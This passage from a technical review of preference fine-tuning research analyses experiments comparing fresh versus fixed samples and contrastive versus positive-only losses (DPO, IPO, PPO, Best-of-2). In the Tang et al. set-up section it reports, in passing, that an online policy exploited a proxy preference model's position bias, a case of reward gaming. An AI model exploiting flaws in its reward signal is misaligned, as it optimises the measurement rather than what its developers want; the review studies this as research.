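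Training several times on the same responses had less consistent effects. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Best-of-N did better with two passes than with one, but too many passes could make it worse. In Skew Length, two or four passes worked better than one, and PPO became unstable at eight. On the bandit, RWR learned faster with five passes than with two, and faster with ten than with seven. This irregular pattern may be due as much to variation between runs as to reuse.

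Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reused responses to clipping, which stops a response from contributing once its probability has changed too much. Best-of-N has no such limit, so repeated passes pull the policy back towards the older version that generated the responses. This could explain why PPO and best-of-N differ, but it doesn't fully explain PPO's own results. With the default batch of 64, eight passes mean that the last update uses responses seven updates old, and this did little harm in Min Length. A batch of 256 contains responses at most three updates old, yet it slowed PPO down. PPO clips in both cases, so neither clipping nor age alone explains the difference.

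### Adding a push-down term on fixed data

To study the loss, Tajwar and colleagues trained every method on a fixed dataset. On the bandit, they compared best-of-N and RWR, which are positive-only, with IPO, which is contrastive. They also added a push-down term to best-of-N:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \beta \sum_{y_j \neq y_{\text{best}}} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

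Here $\beta$ is the weight on the push-down term, not the KL penalty, and it was usually 1. Of the ten responses to each prompt, one was pushed up and nine were pushed down with the same weight. The push-down term can fall without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, which made training unstable. The experimenters therefore stopped pushing down a response once its probability fell below a threshold.

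Comparing best-of-N with and without this term isolates the effect of a push-down term better than any other comparison in the paper. Both versions use the same responses from the same reference policy and imitate the same winner with the same weight. Comparing DPO with Pref-FT changes more, because DPO also reweights the preferred response and measures both responses against the reference policy.

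Adding the term substantially improved best-of-N under both reward functions and brought it close to IPO. The gap between IPO and RWR, the better of the two positive-only methods, was smaller under $R_2$. In a simpler version of the bandit with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO under $R_2$. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood is good enough when there are few possible responses.

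At the very start of training, the added term does little more than make the update larger. The ten responses come from the reference policy, which is also the current policy at that point, so the earlier result for fresh pairs applies. With $\beta = 1$ and no response below the threshold, the expected first update is twice as long and points in the same direction. A longer step is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the experimenters searched for the best learning rate in each experiment and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels a constant change in gradient size. The term could help by making the updates less noisy, since it takes a gradient from all ten responses, while plain best-of-N uses only the winner's. It could also change the direction of the expected update later, when the policy has moved away from the reference policy but the dataset has stayed the same.

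The methods with a push-down term also moved further from the reference policy, which could by itself explain a higher reward. Tajwar and colleagues therefore plotted reward against KL divergence. Under $R_1$, IPO still had the better trade-off between the two.

On the length tasks, Tajwar et al. compared DPO with Pref-FT and offline RWR. DPO produced much shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length, while all three methods performed similarly in Mode Length. DPO also raised the gold reward by more than Pref-FT did on both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The advantage of a contrastive loss therefore extends to real instructions and to a 7-billion-parameter model. However, this evidence comes from comparing DPO with Pref-FT, which is a looser comparison than best-of-N with and without a push-down term. They tested the added term only on the bandit.

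### What happened to the two likelihoods

Tajwar and colleagues then tracked how the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses changed relative to the reference policy. For the language models, they measured this on held-out pairs.

| Setting | Loss | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, few prompts | IPO | Rises | Falls |
| Bandit, many prompts | IPO | Falls | Falls |
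| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | DPO | Falls | Falls |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | Pref-FT | Rises | Rises |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | DPO | Rises | Falls |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | Pref-FT | Rises | Rises |

Pref-FT raised the likelihood of the rejected responses although it never trained on them. The gap between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses ended up close to zero under Pref-FT but grew under DPO, even on AlpacaFarm, where DPO made both less likely and shifted probability to other responses. DPO still improved the gold reward there, so its advantage cannot have come simply from learning to repeat the preferred responses.

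The effects of offline DPO are hard to predict because its contrastive loss specifies how two responses should compare, but not which other responses gain probability. Tajwar et al. call this extrapolation and note that it can produce good or bad responses. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't correct bad responses that gain probability, whereas on-policy training is likely to sample them in a later batch, where the reward model can give them a low score.

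Tajwar et al. suggest that DPO could raise the likelihood of the preferred responses on UltraFeedback because the two responses in each pair differ more in meaning than those in AlpacaFarm. An UltraFeedback pair might contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, while both AlpacaFarm responses come from the same small model. This explanation fits the gradient conditions derived earlier, but the two settings also differ in model size, model family, prompts and reference policy. An experiment that kept the model fixed and changed only the similarity of the responses would be a better test. In the bandit experiment, the preferred responses began to lose likelihood when the number of prompts grew and the model stayed the same size, which suggests another cause.

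### Combining fresh samples with a contrastive loss

For the combined experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained on-policy versions of IPO on the bandit and DPO on the length tasks. They formed pairs from several fresh responses to each prompt, ranking the responses with the true reward on the bandit and with the reward model on the length tasks. The table gives the results at convergence, with the spreads in brackets.

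| Method | Samples | Push-down term | Bandit reward under $R_1$ (higher is better) | Min Length (lower is better) | Skew Length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO/IPO | Fixed | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| On-policy RWR | Fresh | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| On-policy DPO/IPO | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| PPO | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |

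Comparing offline with on-policy DPO or IPO shows the effect of fresh samples most clearly, because the loss is the same. On the bandit, fresh samples raised the reward from 0.82 to 0.92, a difference well above the spreads. In Min Length, they made training faster but did not improve the final result, because offline DPO had already reduced the length to 1.0 and had almost no room to improve. In Skew Length, they reduced the length from 11.8 to 0.0, but the offline result has a spread of 14.0. The caption does not define the spreads. If they are standard deviations across runs, some offline runs probably ended near zero while others stayed far above it, since a length cannot be negative.

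In Skew Length, offline DPO converged after 0.12 hours to a worse result than on-policy DPO, which took 0.4 hours to reach zero, so a lack of training time doesn't explain the difference. The offline dataset already consisted mostly of shortened responses, which the reward favoured, but fresh samples helped the policy improve beyond what it had learned from those examples.

The effect of the push-down term is harder to isolate, because no two rows differ only in that term. Replacing on-policy RWR with on-policy IPO raised the bandit reward by 0.04. On the length tasks, replacing it with on-policy DPO shortened responses by 64.5 in Min Length and 15.8 in Skew Length. But RWR and DPO also differ in how they weight responses and use the reference policy. On the length tasks, RWR also sampled only one response per prompt, while on-policy DPO needs at least two to form a pair.

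Because of these other differences, two methods in the same cell of a four-cell design can differ by as much as methods in different cells. PPO, like on-policy DPO, has both fresh samples and a push-down term, but its responses were longer than DPO's by 19.5 in Min Length and 15.8 in Skew Length. In Skew Length, PPO did no better on average than RWR, which has no push-down term. Someone who compared RWR only with PPO would conclude that the push-down term has no effect in Skew Length, but would credit it with the whole improvement after comparing RWR only with DPO.

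Tajwar and colleagues suggest that DPO makes better use of each batch than PPO. In their account, fresh samples expose the policy to more of the possible responses, and the contrastive loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal for choosing among them. They did not measure the noise in the gradients, so this remains a conjecture. They also warn that on-policy DPO may not always beat PPO.

The length tasks may favour DPO for another reason. The best possible response in Min Length and Skew Length is empty, so a policy can succeed just by learning to stop immediately. Likewise, the only perfect response under $R_1$ is a sequence of ten 70s. Converging quickly on one response is no disadvantage on these tasks, but real prompts usually have many good answers.

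### The missing cells

The results table has no row for a positive-only loss on a fixed dataset, such as Pref-FT or offline RWR. Without it, the table yields no interaction. The other three cells do show what the missing result would have to be if the two effects simply added up. Using IPO or DPO for the push-down cells and RWR for the positive-only cell, it would be:

| | Bandit under $R_1$ | Min Length | Skew Length |
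|---|---|---|---|
| Missing result if the effects are additive | 0.78 | 65.5 | 27.6 |

On the bandit, for example, this is 0.82 + 0.88 − 0.92 = 0.78. If offline RWR scored 0.70, fresh samples would add 0.18 to a positive-only loss but only 0.10 to IPO, so the benefits of the two factors would partly overlap. If offline RWR scored 0.80, fresh samples would add 0.08 to the positive-only loss and 0.10 to IPO, so each factor would help slightly more with the other present.

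In Min Length, the benefits of on-policy sampling and negative gradients probably overlap. Fresher samples shortened RWR's responses in the sampling experiment, so an offline RWR run would probably end above 65.5. Fresh samples would then help RWR but not DPO, which had already nearly solved the task. The experiments on fixed data did include offline RWR and Pref-FT in Min Length and Skew Length, and both did worse than DPO. Tuning those runs the same way and reporting them in the same table would have provided the missing comparison.

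Tajwar and colleagues call the benefits of the two factors complementary because combining them beat using either alone in most of their tests. This is a weaker claim than a positive interaction, since a combination can do best even when the two effects overlap heavily. For example, with the invented score of 0.70 for offline RWR, the combination would still come first at 0.92.

The other gap is in the tasks. Tajwar and colleagues ran the combined experiment only on the bandit and the length tasks, never on the full-scale preference data:

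| Task | Age of samples varied | Loss varied on fixed data | Fresh samples combined with DPO or IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlpacaFarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| UltraFeedback | No | Yes | No |

For realistic data, Tajwar et al. point to other methods that pair a contrastive loss with on-policy or rejection sampling. Those methods perform well, but their results don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the sampling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) later made a more controlled comparison, where offline and online DPO differed only in their training data. Online DPO did significantly better across three seeds. Both versions include a term that pushes down the probability of rejected responses, so the comparison measures the benefit of fresh samples under a contrastive loss, but it also doesn't show whether that benefit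 depends on the loss.

In the preprint abstract, Tajwar and colleagues report as their main finding that methods perform better when they use on-policy sampling "or" push down the likelihood of some responses. In the abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they write "and" instead. *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, a related ICML poster by the same researchers (Singh, Tajwar and colleagues), uses "or", as the preprint does. "Or" fits the full-scale results better, since fresh samples helped RWR on AlpacaFarm and offline DPO beat Pref-FT on both datasets. If "and" means that a method needs both, only the bandit and length tasks support it, and even there offline DPO nearly solved Min Length without fresh samples.

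### The mode-seeking explanation

Tajwar and colleagues explain both factors by the direction of a KL divergence. Supervised training on a fixed dataset minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy, and tends to spread probability over every response that the target favours. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, which tends to concentrate probability on good responses that are already fairly likely (mode-seeking). Suppose the policy gives two good answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 and a bad one 0.65, while the target gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A small step on the forward KL changes the three logits in the proportions (0.15, 0.40, −0.55), so the rarer good answer's logit rises most. A small step on the reverse KL changes them in the proportions (0.42,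 0.16, −0.58), so the more common good answer's logit rises most. The researchers prove that on-policy methods are mode-seeking for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they assume that on-policy weighted likelihood methods such as RWR optimise the same objective. On fresh samples, the expected RWR update maximises the average of the exponentiated reward, with no KL penalty. Their argument for contrastive losses is also indirect, because they show only that a suitable rejected response can speed up the shift towards the preferred one.

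Later work complicates this idea. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, used bell-shaped distributions to study how much of an old skill a model forgets while learning a new one. When the policy had a single peak, training with the reverse KL lost slightly more overlap with the old skill than training with the forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). When the policy had two peaks, the forward KL lost 0.12, while the reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. The effect of an objective can therefore depend on the starting policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual intuition about forward and reverse KL does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the choice of penalty also changes the target distribution.

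## Tang et al. 2024: holding the loss fixed and changing the samples

Tang and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed where the responses came from. In their main experiment, they trained some policies on a fixed dataset and others on fresh samples, all with IPO, so both groups had the same loss term pushing down rejected responses. They chose IPO over PPO because PPO is built for on-policy samples and has no obvious offline version. IPO also needs no second network to estimate expected reward. A later experiment repeats the comparison with a positive-only loss, so the two experiments together cover all four combinations of data source and loss type.

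### The set-up

The preference data came from four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's two sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chat Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers side by side.

1. The researchers trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original comparisons and relabelled every pair with it.
2. They trained a reference policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses from all four datasets.
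3. The offline policies trained with IPO on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online policies, the researchers trained a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabelled pairs. At each update, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy model picked the winner, and IPO trained the policy on the result.

A preference model reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better, whereas a reward model scores each response separately. Even after training on randomly ordered pairs, the proxy model kept a small bias towards one position, and the online policy easily exploited it. Tang et al. therefore ran the proxy model on each pair in both orders and used the difference between the two outputs.

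The second step makes the comparison cleaner than most because the reference policy had already learned to imitate the responses in the fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues therefore treat that dataset as roughly equivalent to pairs sampled from the reference policy. This means the offline and online policies train on similar text at the start, although the gold model labels the offline pairs and the proxy model labels the online pairs.

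Each standard run made 4,000 updates with 32 pairs per update. The regularisation constant $\beta$, which plays the role of $\tau$ in the IPO formula given earlier, was 0.1, so the target for the gap between the two log-ratios was 5. (The main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but the general loss in the appendix gives $1/(2\beta)$, which fits the researchers' statement that a larger $\beta$ regularises more strongly.) All online policies used this configuration. For the offline policies, the researchers also tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and runs of up to 20,000 updates, then pooled the results. This extra tuning gave offline training more chances to do well.

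Tang et al. measured each policy's quality by its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, as judged by the gold model. The opponent had been trained online with the gold model as its judge, so its training used information that the other policies' training did not. At this sample size, the standard error near a 50% win rate is about 1.1 points, not counting variation between training runs. Tang et al. also plotted win rate against each checkpoint's estimated KL divergence from the reference policy.

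### The online advantage

Under both kinds of training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The fall is over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving on its training objective while the gold model rates its responses lower. Online policies generally had a higher win rate than offline policies at a given divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peak win rate was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

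Because the loss is the same, this gap estimates the simple effect of on-policy sampling when a push-down term is present. It doesn't show why fresh samples help. They may help because they include responses that the fixed dataset lacks, because the policy trains on each response while it is still likely to write it, or both.

### Replaying the online run

To separate the effect of the responses from that of their timing, Tang and colleagues saved every batch an online run generated, with the proxy model's labels, and used this data as an offline dataset. They adapted the idea from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), in which one agent played Atari games and both it and a second, passive agent trained on the resulting data, in the same batches and order. The passive agent usually failed to learn from data that was sufficient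 for the active one.

Most of the gap remained when Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets. This meant that the main cause was not bootstrapping, in which an agent uses its own value estimates as targets and so can amplify its own errors. They concluded that the main problem was a neural network extrapolating wrongly from data that rarely covered certain actions. The passive agent could not correct these errors as the active agent did, by trying an overrated action and getting a bad result. The experiment already suggested that offline training could be unsafe even with a loss that does not bootstrap, such as IPO.

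The two Atari agents had different initial weights, but in the language model experiment both policies started from the same reference policy, so replaying the data in its original order should reproduce every update exactly. In practice, the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for most of the run and slowly drifted apart. Tang and colleagues attribute the drift to rounding differences in the hardware. The final policies performed about equally well. Losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge widely.

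The researchers then shuffled the saved data. The prompts, responses and labels are the same as in the online run, but the policy trains on them in a random order. In a run of 4,000 updates, this moves a batch by about 1,300 places on average. Near the start, the policy trains on responses that only a much more advanced policy would write, and near the end on responses that it would no longer give.

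With IPO, training on shuffled online data worked little better than training on the original fixed dataset. The online advantage therefore cannot come only from covering a wider range of responses. On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled data brought the offline policy much closer to the online one.

As the researchers increased the amount of shuffling, the relation between win rate and KL divergence stayed about the same at first and then became clearly worse. Tajwar and colleagues found that responses only three updates old could slow PPO down. The two results may be compatible, because Tajwar and colleagues compared policies after the same number of updates, whereas Tang and colleagues compared them at the same KL divergence. Slightly stale samples could make a policy move more slowly along the same curve, which would show up only when comparing policies after the same number of updates.

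### Better responses and better classification

The shuffled dataset includes weak responses that the policy wrote early in the online run, and some of them appear late in offline training. These responses may have caused offline training's poor results. To test this, Tang et al. had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 updates, at several learning rates, produced policies only slightly better than the reference policy and far worse than the policy that wrote the data.

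Tang and colleagues regard this as a failure of the theory behind offline methods. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the dataset, the ideal IPO policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. They interpret this as an improvement on $\mu$ and suggest that it failed because the theory assumes that $\mu$ could give any response, while a trained policy gives only a narrow set. The formula is weaker than that interpretation, however. It starts from the reference policy and favours responses that would beat $\mu$, so with a large $\beta$ even the ideal policy stays close to the reference policy and may be worse than $\mu$. What needs explaining is that no setting they tried came close.

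The push-down term may be one reason. When a strong policy writes both responses, even the rejected one is usually better than what the reference policy would write, and the reference policy is unlikely to produce it. IPO then pushes down a good response that is already rare, and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is strongest under those conditions.

Tang et al. then tested whether offline policies were simply worse at telling good responses from bad. A policy trained with IPO can be used as a classifier that predicts $y_1$ beats $y_2$ if $\rho_\theta(y_1) > \rho_\theta(y_2)$, meaning that training has raised the probability of $y_1$ by a larger factor. Judged by the gold model, the proxy preference models classified about 70–90% of their training pairs correctly. Offline policies reached about 60–70% on the fixed dataset, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, although they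 wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy correlated only weakly with win rate.

The choice of test pairs helps explain the online policy's poor score. The pairs came from the fixed dataset, which the online policy had never trained on, and its responses soon became unlike those in the dataset. Even on its own samples, no policy ranked responses significantly better than chance. A theoretically optimal policy would rank its own samples correctly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

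Training also lowered the probability of the fixed dataset's preferred responses under every policy, and offline training lowered it the most. The offline policies learned to classify pairs partly by lowering the probability of both responses, but lowering it more for the rejected one.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found a closer link between accuracy and quality when it used three kinds of learned scorer to choose the best of $N$ responses. With large $N$, scorers that predicted held-out preferences more accurately chose better responses. Accuracy therefore matters when a model selects among responses it did not generate, whereas the results of Tang and colleagues concern a policy that generates its own.

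The same paper challenges the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, since they add no new human judgements. It proposes that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple rule from the available comparisons, and online training only has to search for policies that score well under that rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

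Offline IPO still did poorly on the shuffled dataset, which contains the proxy model's labels on exactly the responses that worked for the online policy. A better judge is therefore not enough to close the gap under IPO.

### Removing the push-down term

All these tests used IPO, so offline training may have failed only because the contrastive loss pushes down responses. A loss without that effect might do as well offline as online. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Best-of-2, which is best-of-N training with two responses (called Pref-FT when the dataset is fixed). Best-of-2 has neither a push-down term nor IPO's reference term. Together, the IPO and Best-of-2 runs cover all four combinations of online or offline data, with or without a push-down term. Tang and colleagues describe the Best-of-2 results for three datasets, and they also trained Best-of-2 on shuffled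 online data.

| Comparison | IPO | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples against the fixed dataset | Fresh samples better on all four datasets | Fresh samples better on two of three; no advantage on Chat Arena |
| Shuffled online data against fresh samples | Shuffled data clearly worse, except on Chat Arena | About equal |

The first row answers the question that prompted the test. It shows that online training, with its fresh samples, can beat offline training even when the loss never pushes a response down. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that RWR, another positive-only method, improved with fresher samples.

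The second row is more informative about how the factors combine. Under Best-of-2, an offline policy did about as well as the online one when trained on the online run's responses, regardless of their order. Under IPO, training on those responses was usually not enough to match the online policy. This suggests that both losses need the right responses, but only the contrastive loss also needs them at the right time. Timing would then interact with whether the loss has a push-down term.

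A plain four-cell design could miss this interaction. The win rates below are invented to show how, because the paper presents its results as curves and gives no numbers for these gaps.

| Invented win rates | Fixed dataset | Shuffled online data | Fresh samples | Gain from new responses | Gain from timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 30% | 32% | 50% | +2 | +18 |
| Best-of-2 | 25% | 45% | 45% | +20 | 0 |

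Replacing the fixed dataset with fresh samples adds 20 points under either loss, so the four corner cells show no interaction. The shuffled column shows two large interactions that cancel. New responses help IPO by 18 points less than they help Best-of-2, while timing helps IPO by 18 points more. Tang et al.'s results support an interaction between the push-down term and timing, but do not establish whether the overall interaction between the push-down term and on-policy sampling is positive, negative or zero.

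### Why timing might matter more with a push-down term

Data order shouldn't matter much for a policy with a separate logit for every response. An IPO update on such a policy changes only the two logits in the pair, by an amount that depends on the current gap between them. This is ordinary least-squares fitting, which reaches the same solution in any order given small steps and enough passes. Best-of-2 training on a fixed collection also has a solution that doesn't depend on the order. The harm from shuffling must therefore come from something this simple policy lacks, or from stopping before training has converged.

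A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so pushing one response down also changes the probabilities of many others. An online run soon samples and corrects any bad response that gains probability by accident. A shuffled dataset also contains corrections, but they are for responses that gained probability in a different run, at a different stage of training. Imitating a set of winning responses is less prone to these accidental gains. This explanation is close to the one Ostrovski and colleagues gave for passive agents, but it remains a hypothesis because the language model experiments did not track which responses gained probability after shuffling.

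The same asymmetry appears in plain REINFORCE on old data. Good responses only pull the policy towards the data, while Le Roux and colleagues warn that the push against bad responses has no limit. IPO is milder because its target is finite, but it still lowers the probability of responses whether or not the policy is likely to produce them.

A year later, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the interaction from the other side. Two of them, Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, had also worked on the 2024 paper. They varied the strength of the push-down through the baseline $V$ in REINFORCE, while the samples came from another policy, $\mu$. For a policy with a separate logit per response, they derived where training ends when $V$ is below the average reward in the data, $V^\mu$:

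$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\{\mu(y)(r(y) - V) - \tau,\; 0\}}{V^\mu - V}$$

The constant $\tau$, which is unrelated to the $\tau$ in IPO, makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose 10% of the data is the blotting advice, with reward 1; 50% is the suggestion to visit a dry cleaner, with reward 0.6; and 40% is the hot wash, with reward 0. The average reward is then 0.4.

| Baseline $V$ | Blotting (reward 1) | Dry cleaner (reward 0.6) | Hot wash (reward 0) |
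|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The best response, the blotting advice, loses probability because it is rare in the data, and a stronger push-down term lowers its probability further until it disappears. If the policy then generates the next dataset, it cannot recover that advice. With fresh samples at every update, the baseline would not change the expected update.

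Arnal and colleagues recommend using a lower baseline when the data is further from the current policy, though a very low baseline slows learning. They confirmed this pattern in bandit experiments and by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning tasks. Their work supports the general claim that push-down terms are less useful on another policy's samples. But as Cao and colleagues point out, a lower baseline also keeps the policy closer to the data, so the work doesn't isolate the effect of the push-down term.

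### Doubts about the Best-of-2 result

The match between shuffled and fresh samples under Best-of-2 holds only over the KL range that these runs covered, and a positive-only loss may not move the policy very far. Suppose, in an idealised case, that the fixed dataset consists of pairs from the reference policy, the judge is perfect, and the policy learns to reproduce the winners exactly. The policy then behaves as if it picked the better of two reference responses, so it beats a fresh reference response two times out of three, at a KL divergence of only $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$. More training on the same pairs would not move it further from the reference.

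An online policy can repeat the process on its own improved responses. After five perfect rounds, the policy is equivalent to picking the best of 32 reference responses, which beats a fresh reference response 97% of the time at a divergence of about 2.5. The winners from all five rounds, shuffled together, would beat a fresh reference response 85% of the time on average. A policy that imitated this mixture would therefore be worse than the online policy that produced it.

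This does not contradict the experiment, because Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence. A policy trained on shuffled data could follow the same curve as the online policy but stop at a lower divergence. Every curve starts from the same reference policy at zero divergence, so methods are hard to tell apart at small divergences. A stronger test would train policies with both losses to the same, larger divergence, if Best-of-2 can reach it, and compare the effect of shuffling there.

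Tang et al. do not make clear whether the shuffled Best-of-2 runs used data from an online Best-of-2 run or reused data from the online IPO run. If they reused the IPO data, the offline policy imitated the winning responses of the online IPO policy, which may have been better than the online Best-of-2 policy. This could hide any harm from training on the samples in shuffled order.

Chat Arena fits the interpretation least well. Under IPO, shuffled data came close to fresh samples, so timing mattered little even with a push-down term. Under Best-of-2, the fixed dataset was as good as fresh samples and slightly better at high divergence, so new responses were not needed either. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning responses may be enough on this dataset. The effect of timing under each loss therefore varies by dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Is On-Policy Data always the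 Best Choice*, also found that on-policy samples are not always the best data for DPO.

### Larger policies

Tang et al. also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy preference model. Larger policies reached higher peak win rates at a similar KL divergence but still over-optimised, as one would expect if the proxy model is the bottleneck.

For each policy size, the researchers divided each method's 90th-percentile result across runs by the corresponding online result. On two of the three datasets they describe, the gap between shuffled online data and fresh samples shrank considerably as the policy grew, while the gap between the original fixed dataset and fresh samples shrank more slowly. Chat Arena showed no clear trend.

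Larger policies trained with IPO thus began to behave more like the small policies trained with Best-of-2, with more of the online advantage coming from having the right responses and less from their timing. One would expect this if shuffling causes harm through shared parameters, since a larger network can change one response with less effect on others. The interaction seen at 770 million parameters might therefore be much weaker in the far larger models that developers train today.

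The training setup also differed between policy sizes. To save computation, the researchers used batches of 16 pairs for the 3-billion-parameter policy and 8 for the largest, and made fewer updates. A shorter run contains fewer versions of the policy, so shuffling moves each response a shorter distance, which may by itself reduce the harm. Supervised training made three or four passes over the data for the smallest policy, about one for the middle size, and half a pass for the largest. Ren and Sutherland found that responses lost likelihood faster during DPO after longer supervised training. The smallest policy may therefore have been more vulnerable to the push-down term because of its longer supervised training as well as its size.

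### Which policies wrote the two responses

In the last experiment, Tang and colleagues looked for a fixed dataset that would work better. They built pairs from three stages of an online run: the reference policy, the policy after 800 updates and the policy after 4,000. They labelled every pair with the gold model, then trained offline policies with IPO.

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the reference policy? | Difference in quality | Result with offline IPO |
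|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset (similar to two reference responses) | Yes | Small | Hard to beat |
| Reference policy and 800-update policy | One response | Large | Competitive with the original; the better of the two varies by dataset |
| 800-update policy and 4,000-update policy | No | Large | Worse |
| 4,000-update policy, twice | No | Small | Worse |

Including at least one response from the reference policy mattered most. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses in a pair didn't help by itself, since pairs from the 800-update and 4,000-update policies did no better than pairs from the 4,000-update policy alone. The datasets with the best responses gave the worst results.

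Tang et al. explain this by noting that data close to the reference policy is nearly on-policy when training begins, so the policy can make at least one good improvement before the data becomes stale. They therefore don't conclude that offline methods must always do worse than online ones. A team that regularly replaces its dataset with responses from the latest policy is training partly online.

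The push-down term may explain the second row more specifically. When one response comes from the reference policy and the other from the 800-update policy, the reference policy's response is usually rejected. IPO then lowers the probability of a response that the starting policy often generates, which is when a push-down step is safest. In the third and fourth rows, IPO lowers the probability of responses that the starting policy would seldom generate.

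Repeating this experiment with Best-of-2, a positive-only loss, would test that explanation. If the push-down term causes the problem, the ranking should reverse, because the model would be imitating the winners of pairs from the 4,000-update policy, the strongest available. Tang and colleagues report the experiment only for IPO.

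## Repeating the comparison with responses from other models

Tang and colleagues' fixed dataset resembled the reference policy's own text. But in many preference datasets, other models or people wrote the responses, so replacing them with responses from the model being trained can change the quality of the text as well as its source.

Later studies varied which model generated the responses. In most of them, the model being trained generated its own responses only once, before training began. These responses are samples from the reference policy, so the studies test whether the source of the responses matters, not whether it helps to keep generating new ones during training.

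### Own and borrowed responses under two losses

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained a model on either its own responses or another model's, using a positive-only or a contrastive loss in each case. The model was EuroLLM-9B, an instruction-tuned multilingual model, and the training data covered 20,000 instructions in English and six other European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each instruction, and a reward model scored them. The positive-only runs used SFT on the highest-scoring response. The contrastive runs used DPO, with that same response as the preferred one and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the prompt's average as the rejected one. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

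They report results for each language separately. The table below averages the seven languages with equal weight, for the runs that trained on one language at a time. The scores come from EuroEval, a collection of tests that includes reading comprehension, knowledge and commonsense reasoning. EuroLLM-9B averaged 56.5 before this training.

| Who wrote the responses | SFT on the best response | DPO | Effect of using DPO |
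|---|---|---|---|
| aya-3B | 51.9 | 56.6 | +4.7 |
| EuroLLM-9B itself | 55.7 | 57.2 | +1.5 |
| Effect of using own responses | +3.8 | +0.6 | Interaction: −3.2 |

The interaction is negative. The model's own responses helped SFT much more than DPO, and DPO's advantage was largest on responses from other models. The pattern was stronger when the researchers trained on all seven languages together. In that setting, the model's own responses added 6.7 points under SFT and 0.2 under DPO, for an interaction of about −6.5.

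These scores mostly reflect how well each method avoided making the model worse. SFT on aya-3B's responses in all seven languages lowered EuroLLM-9B's average to 49.8, close to aya-3B's own 49.1, because a positive-only loss trains the model to write like the weaker one. DPO on the same data left the average almost unchanged, at 56.7.

The negative gradient may not be the reason DPO did less damage than SFT. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs, and DPO also has a reference policy that limits how far the model moves. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings after a sweep, but they don't report how far each policy moved from its starting point. SFT might have done much less damage with a lower learning rate or a similar limit on how far the model moves.

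### Authorship or quality

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO's gains require the model's own responses, and that who wrote the responses, rather than their quality, explains the gap between these and responses from other models. Their evidence under DPO is thin. Training on its own responses improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each trained alone or jointly), and training on responses from other models improved it in 8. The largest gain from other models' responses was 1.7 points, in Danish, where the model's own responses gained 1.0 and 1.1 points in the two settings. Almost all of the 1.7-point gain came from one test of word meanings, on which the score rose from 45 to 56.

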